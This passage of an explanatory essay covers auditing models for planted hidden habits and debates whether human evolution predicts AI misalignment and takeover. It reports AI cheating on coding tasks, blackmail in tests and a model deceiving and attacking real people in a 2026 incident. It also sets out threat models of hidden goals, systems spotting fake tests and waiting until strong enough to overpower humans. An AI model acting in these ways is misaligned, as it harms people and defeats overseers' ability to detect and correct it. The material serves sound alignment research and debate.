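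Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless habits: believing false claims about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They taught each habit to small models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they worked the habit into the data for one stage of the model's original training. This version's habits were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to find with activation oracles and steering.

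The researchers also trained new models on answers from models that already had a habit. Activation oracles led to the right answer 16.3% of the time for these new models, compared with 41.1% for models taught the habit directly. This may be because direct training often uses unnatural text, which leaves its own trace. The new models learned from ordinary-looking answers, so they wouldn't have picked up that trace.

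Greater realism didn't always make a habit harder to find. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated training data reliably hid the traces. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount, activation oracles did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, substantially better in two, and about the same in four. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and results may differ for larger models with more serious faults.

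They also tested the *Jacobian lens*, a 2026 method that translates activations from the middle of a network into words. It corrects for how a network's representations change from layer to layer, which makes it more useful in early layers than the older *logit lens*. Neither the Jacobian lens nor activation oracles worked reliably across habits and training methods. The best results generally came from comparing a model with the version from before it learned the habit. If a proxy goal formed during a model's main training, an auditor may have no such version. Even if the auditor had an earlier copy, it would lack many ordinary skills, so most of the differences between the two would be unrelated to the proxy.

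Nobody planted the mouse's attraction to the corner, and Mini and colleagues could strengthen it with a simple edit, but they knew from the mouse's behaviour what to look for. Even the most realistic of the planted habits was taught by training examples, whereas no CoinRun level taught the agent to run past a coin. It is still unclear whether a goal that forms without being taught leaves a trace that an auditor who doesn't already know the goal could recognise.

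## How far is evolution a guide to AI training?

Tests and audits can't yet show what an AI system would do with far more power than any system has had. Some writers therefore look to human evolution, the only process that has produced minds as capable as ours. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people later invented contraceptives. An AI system might likewise behave well throughout training and pursue something else once it has the power to do so.

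### The argument

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects that some AI system will eventually master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this jump a "sharp left turn". He argues that the system's abilities will generalize further than its *alignment*, the match between what it pursues and what its developers want, and predicts that its good behaviour won't carry over to the new fields.

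His main example is human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have reasoned about which actions would spread their genes. Humans can, but they still eat and have sex for the old reasons, and they invented condoms. Human abilities, however, carried over very well to new tasks. People reached the moon although natural selection had never favored skill at rocket engineering.

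To explain the difference, Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because it helps with almost everything. Nothing similar pushes a system towards the goal its developers intended, since good reasoning can serve any goal. Greater ability may also undo earlier safety training, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

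*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, brings the argument to a general audience. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that the book uses evolution to challenge the intuition that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI. Overcoming Bias' review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, lists some of its examples. Someone who knew only how selection had shaped our ancestors would have struggled to predict that people would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's eventual preferences to be just as hard to predict from its training.

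Their conclusion is much stronger. In a passage that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, they say that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Evolution could support the modest conclusion that good behaviour in one environment doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, or the strong conclusion that attempts to align a superintelligence will very probably fail.

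Read carefully, the book uses evolution, along with examples from AI, to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated. Its strong conclusion also depends on two separate premises: some of the resulting faults are hard to notice or repair, and some appear only late, after a system has reflected on its own aims or built other AI systems. The book accepts that the situation would be different if all the faults were visible early and easy to fix.

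Some critics think that few readers would notice the book's separate premises, and that the book says too little about what happens when developers examine a partly trained system and adjust the training. Separating the premises is still useful because each needs its own evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a powerful system has a 90% chance of learning a dangerous proxy goal, developers fail to find and fix it in half of those cases, and half of those failures end in catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then $0.9\times0.5\times0.5\approx0.23$. Even if evidence from evolution made it certain that the system would learn such a goal, the risk would rise only to 0.25. Most of the disagreement about the strong conclusion is therefore about the later steps, to which evolution is less relevant.

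The Overcoming Bias review objects that the book's argument would also apply to our descendants, who will change through selection and culture. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, we should expect them to be as dangerous as AI. A reply posted under the review argues by analogy that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but changes by a knowledgeable and well-meaning engineer might not. This supports the book's argument only if AI developers are closer to making random changes than to engineering, which is disputed.

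According to the review, past training also probably reveals something about later behaviour, and CoinRun supports this view. Someone listing the simple rules that fitted the training levels could have included "run to the right", but the list wouldn't have shown which rule the agent had learned.

### Does selection shape minds or only learners?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that natural selection doesn't train minds the way developers train AI systems. Selection changes genes, which help build a brain that can learn and which determine some of what that brain finds rewarding. What a person ends up wanting also depends on a lifetime of learning, and selection doesn't correct that learning when it goes against fitness.

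Pope therefore compares ancestral and modern people to two systems with the same initial design that learned from different data, rather than to one trained system in two environments. A person who grows up with contraceptives and office careers forms her aims in the modern world.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that *gradient descent*, the standard method for training neural networks, can directly adjust every connection in a network. Natural selection can change only the genome, which doesn't store what an organism learns during its life. They compare selection to an outer algorithm that trains a second algorithm, which in turn trains a network. It would not be surprising if that network had quirks that were hard to predict from the outer algorithm's objective.

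They think human learning is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is, and a more reassuring one. For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably grow up to agree. But that only shows that people hold the view while they live in the culture that taught it to them. A better test would be whether they keep it after moving to a country where mortgages are common.

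The objection is strong against the human examples, especially small families, where people may have learned the relevant goal recently. It is weaker against the animal traps, since mayflies presumably inherited their attraction to polarised light rather than learning it from roads. The liking for sweetness falls in between because it is partly inborn and partly learned.

Direct control over a network's connections doesn't prevent proxy goals. Gradient descent adjusted the CoinRun agent's whole network, and the agent still learned to run to the right. Evidence from machine learning is therefore enough to support the modest conclusion that training can produce proxy goals. Pope's objection weakens the inference from how far people have departed from fitness to how far AI systems will depart from their training.

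Researchers could test how much the extra layer matters by training one group of agents directly, evolving the rewards and learning rules of another group on the same levels, and then moving the coin for both. If the second group misgeneralized far more often, natural selection would be too pessimistic a model of ordinary training.

### Concepts before motives

Selection also couldn't have attached our ancestors' motives to the concept of inclusive fitness, because they didn't have that concept. A language model, however, learns about honesty and human welfare from text before its developers fine-tune its behaviour, so they can try to attach its motives to concepts it already has.

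Soares would answer that understanding a goal doesn't make anyone adopt it. People now understand inclusive fitness, yet few want to eat only as much as reproduction requires. But humans evolved their drives long before they understood inclusive fitness, so the human case is weak evidence about what happens when training shapes the motives of a system that already understands the goal.

Language models themselves provide better evidence than evolution does, but that evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning does make them follow many instructions about how to treat people. But in the replays of the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 could usually tell investigators that its attack would harm a real person, and it continued anyway. Having the concept of harm was not enough to stop it. A useful experiment would teach the same values to some models before they learn the relevant concepts and to others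 afterward, then compare how they behave in new settings.

### Was the human jump in ability a special case?

Soares's argument also needs a large jump in ability, and Pope thinks the human one had a cause that AI development lacks. For most animals, whatever an individual learns dies with it. Human culture removed this limit. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, which comes to about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned passed into culture, it would accumulate roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic change:

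$$\frac{1.2\times10^{9}}{10^{4}}=1.2\times10^{5}$$

The estimate is crude, since it treats one learning update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this is conservative because the brain probably learns more from each update. In his view, individual brains improved gradually, and human abilities grew rapidly when people could build on what earlier generations had learned.

AI developers could not make a similar gain by ceasing to discard learning, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small learners that they soon delete. Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to create an inner learning process with no reward related to human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

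He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly in other ways, for example if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data. He considers the second riskier, because a system that repeatedly learns from data it has chosen could drift away from human values. But he expects alignment methods to keep working after most advances. He lists eight methods and eleven advances, such as more efficient training, and proposes randomly pairing a method with an advance and checking whether the advance makes the method less effective.

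This would test Soares's claim more directly than any fact about apes. But most of the listed advances make a model cheaper or better without giving it new ways to act, so a method could keep working through all eleven and still fail when a system gains the ability to copy itself, deceive its supervisors or direct its own learning.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. Optimists say that a robust motive to be helpful can guide a system through many unfamiliar situations. Pessimists doubt that the motive will stay robust if the system keeps learning on its own and repeatedly changes the concepts it thinks with. The post's conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Results from closely supervised models can't settle this dispute, because the pessimists' prediction is about systems that learn with much less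 supervision.

### Is fitness a target at all?

Other critics reject the premise that selection was aiming at fitness. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured trait can change. In industrial England, soot darkened the trees and made pale peppered moths easier for birds to find, so dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths outnumbered dark ones again.

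Selection can lower a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water. Once every plant has a trunk, the advantage disappears, but each still puts energy into wood that could have gone into fruit.

Breeding shows the same distinction. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all of them reproduce, but only half of the dark ones. All else being equal, pale moths then have twice the fitness of dark ones. But the breeder wants paleness, and fitness only describes the result of selecting for it.

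On this view, selection gave people many separate desires, including for sex, children and status, and people still have them. Most parents still work hard to keep their children alive. Evolution might then be weak evidence that trained goals *last*, particularly if developers reward the same thing throughout training while the traits that natural selection favours keep changing.

The modest argument survives this objection because it doesn't need a single target, only drives that used to lead to one result and now lead to another. The change can be most dramatic when the drives don't prescribe any particular action. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but once people knew how to eradicate smallpox, these same drives led them to do it, which was unlike anything our ancestors had done.

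Consistently rewarding one thing doesn't guarantee that an AI learns the intended goal either, since the CoinRun agent learned a proxy goal from a reward that never changed. Developers of language models also don't reward only one thing, because they train a model in stages with different aims.

In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents retrained on a new object still partly valued features of the old one. Researchers could measure how much a consistent reward helps by comparing agents trained on one fixed reward with agents whose reward changed during training, using the same number of levels that distinguish the goals for both groups.

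### Have people done badly by natural selection?

Some critics consider humans a success even by the standard of fitness. People outnumber the other great apes by several orders of magnitude. Rulers and nobles often planned for the survival of their bloodlines. Using a condom doesn't always reduce fitness, because an unwanted child can leave parents with less for the children they already have. On a broader version of this view, selection favours whatever persists, and a species that might spread to other stars is doing extremely well.

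Defenders of the analogy reply that the size of the human population is the wrong measure, because selection acts on *relative* fitness. A gene can spread by helping its carriers outcompete others, even while it drives the whole species towards extinction.

They also point to sperm banks, where some donors have fathered hundreds of children. Most men ignore this opportunity, including those who understand evolution well. Setting aside limits on donation, a man who could have 200 children this way but has two is having a hundredth as many as he could, which would count as very large regret in the terms used for trained agents.

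The argument from survival has another weakness. Surviving and spreading help with almost any goal, so people would probably try to do both regardless of what selection had favoured. An AI system that survived and spread for its own purposes would also do well by this standard, but that would not reassure the people who built it.

| Standard | How humans have done |
|---|---|
| Number of living people | Extremely well compared with other apes |
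| Descendants, compared with the most a person could leave | Badly, for most people with modern options |
| Survival of humanity over the very long term | Unknown |

Better population data won't settle which row matters. The second row is closest to an AI developer's question, which is whether a system pursues the intended goal when it has other options. The first row is still relevant because a system with the wrong goal might produce much of what people want as a by-product. Humans have so far spread their genes as a by-product of pursuing other goals, although birth rates are now falling.

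The luck may also depend on how many people are involved. Billions of people with different aims have shaped the human population, and their departures from fitness partly cancel out. One defender of the success view accepts that the comparison fails if a single AI system suddenly takes control. That would be like giving one medieval person unlimited magical power and hoping that what they wished for happened to result in many descendants.

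### Developers can look ahead

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the analogy helps explain why training doesn't automatically produce the intended goal in new environments, but he doesn't think it helps in judging how hard alignment is. His most basic objection is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers want AI systems to behave well in them.

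Developers also have tools that evolution lacked. They can observe a system in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail, and shape its behaviour in finer detail than evolution could. They can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train it not to seek power or try to copy itself, whereas natural selection strongly rewarded reproduction.

Soares had already accepted part of this in 2022, when he wrote that people who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did. He disagrees about whether current methods use that advantage well enough.

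A common reply to MacAskill is that his points concern the whole process of developing an AI, while the analogy concerns what a single round of training produces. This reply defends the modest conclusion but not the strong one, because if developers inspect a system after each round and correct what they find, the whole process determines how the system turns out.

A better reply is that developers can't test the situation that matters most, in which a system has a real chance to seize power. They can offer it a fake chance, but a capable system may recognise that it is fake. They can also give it real power in small steps, but a system that behaves well with a little power may not behave well with a lot.

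Researchers can measure how useful foresight is. In small mazes, they removed proxy goals by searching for levels that revealed them, which evolution could never have done on purpose. Foresight has worked less well for language models. Investigators often missed hidden behaviours that other researchers had planted, and Anthropic had noticed that Mythos 5 could be reckless but had not anticipated deception aimed at real people.

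The fairest way to test the comparison with evolution would be to have developers predict failures before each release. They could write down which failures they expect in new settings and how often, and an outside group could count the ones they missed. The comparison would be weaker if the misses stayed small over a long period as systems gained abilities, and stronger if new kinds of failure repeatedly surprised developers.

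### How predictable is training?

Some defenders of the analogy argue that many different minds could pass the same training, and only a few of them would have the goal their developers intended. Selection can leave a trait unconstrained, as it did with the color of a tiger's coat. The orange stands out to people, but many prey animals can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers were under little pressure to be green. A test likewise puts no pressure on whatever it doesn't measure.

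However, inductive bias makes some of the minds that could pass much more likely than others, so counting them isn't enough. Training is therefore more predictable than the tiger example suggests, but it can still be unsafe, because "go right" may be simpler for a network to learn than "get the coin".

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI's preferences could be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. In the experiments that repeated training with different random seeds, the copies did about equally well on familiar tests but sometimes differed in new situations. Repeating the training of large language models would be expensive, but it would show directly whether their behaviour in unfamiliar settings varies as much.

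### Is selective breeding a better comparison?

If the main difference between evolution and AI training is that developers choose what to reward, selective breeding looks like a closer match to AI training. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by deciding which animals reproduced and where they lived. Dogs are far friendlier to people than wolves, and most rarely attack without provocation. If careful people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the descendants would probably have those traits too, at least within the range of abilities humans have now.

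Breeding still works through genes, so Pope's objection applies to it too. Gradient descent resembles breeding in one respect and human learning in another.

| Process | What it changes | Who chooses what it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Nobody |
| Selective breeding | Genes | The breeder |
| Human learning | Connections in the brain | Partly parents and teachers, but many rewards are inborn |
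| Gradient descent | Connections in a network | The developer |

A developer has more control over an AI than the comparison with natural selection implies. A developer doesn't have to wait for a useful variation to appear, as a breeder does, because gradient descent can adjust a whole network after each batch of examples. A developer can also stop rewarding an AI for bullying, whereas parents can't switch off the pleasure a child may take in it.

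Breeding also gives reason for caution. Breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Those breeders already knew the basic traits of dogs, while AI developers know less about the systems they train.

More importantly, the comparison with dog breeding usually leaves out what happens later. Dogs still live in a world that people control, and no breed has gained the ability to rearrange it. As humans gained that ability, they went from a few ways of satisfying their desires to a huge number. An AI system that moves from answering questions to running companies or laboratories would go through a similar change.

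Suppose dogs became far more intelligent than people. They might keep their affection for owners but find that real ones are often busy or bad-tempered. They could then design artificial owners who play all day, a supernormal stimulus, and lose interest in us. The friendly behaviour of today's dogs doesn't rule this out, because no dog has ever been able to make an artificial owner.

Breeding is thus the better guide to what developers can control during training, while human evolution better illustrates what can happen when a system's options expand. Neither indicates how likely that is for a particular AI. Researchers could take a series of increasingly capable models, train them all to be helpful in the same way, and then give them many more tools in a simulated world. If the more capable models departed from their training less often, breeding would be the better overall model. If they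 departed from it more often or more seriously, the human case would deserve more weight. For the test to work, the models would have to believe the simulation was real, and more capable models are harder to fool.

### Can developers correct mistakes in time?

The strong conclusion requires that developers fail to correct a dangerous goal before a system becomes too powerful to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment methods must work on the first attempt, because developers can learn from an AI's mistakes only while it is too weak to defeat humanity, and a mistake after that is fatal. Evolution offers no example of overseers failing in this way, because nobody was watching over early humans and trying to correct them.

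Barnett and colleagues, writing for the AI company Mechanize, think the boundary will be gradual. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which governments can't simply switch off but which also can't take over the world. Systems in that middle range would make mistakes that people could survive and learn from. The essay cites the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models much more obedient by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them.

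This is good evidence that iteration works when problems are visible. It is weaker evidence about goals that stay hidden until a system has much more power, since a developer can't fix a problem nobody has seen. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about enslaved dragons that wait until they are fully grown and then attack together. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so the story can't show whether slow growth would help.

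They also accuse the book of making claims that no evidence could refute. When models behave well, its supporters can say that the bad goals are still hidden. Soares had anticipated this charge, writing that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he didn't specify the levels and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them, so it is hard to say whether any existing system has passed one.

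The evidence from current AI doesn't clearly favour either side. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as models that cheated on coding tasks or chose blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are rare and look like human faults, not alien drives. But a proxy goal that resembles an ordinary human motive could still do great harm in a system with superhuman power. Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared in November 2025, eight months before Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project. The attack shows that serious failures can happen outside a closed test, but the model seemed to be pursuing its assigned task too ruthlessly, which is far from a plan to destroy humanity.

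People who take the risk of AI takeover seriously also disagree about how large it is. In comments on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, MacAskill calls a risk of 1% to 40% high but not extremely high, and estimates it himself at about 1% to 10%. Supporters of the book stress that they consider current alignment work relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asks how they can be so sure it will remain insufficient, even with more time and help from AI systems of roughly human ability.

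Lawfare's review of the book likewise calls its central thesis unproven, because the thesis depends on several open questions, including how hard alignment is. We can't learn how hard alignment is from evolution, which produced a capable species without foresight and with nobody trying to find or repair the proxies along the way. More direct evidence would come from checking whether repairs made to weaker AI systems keep working as later systems become more capable and independent.
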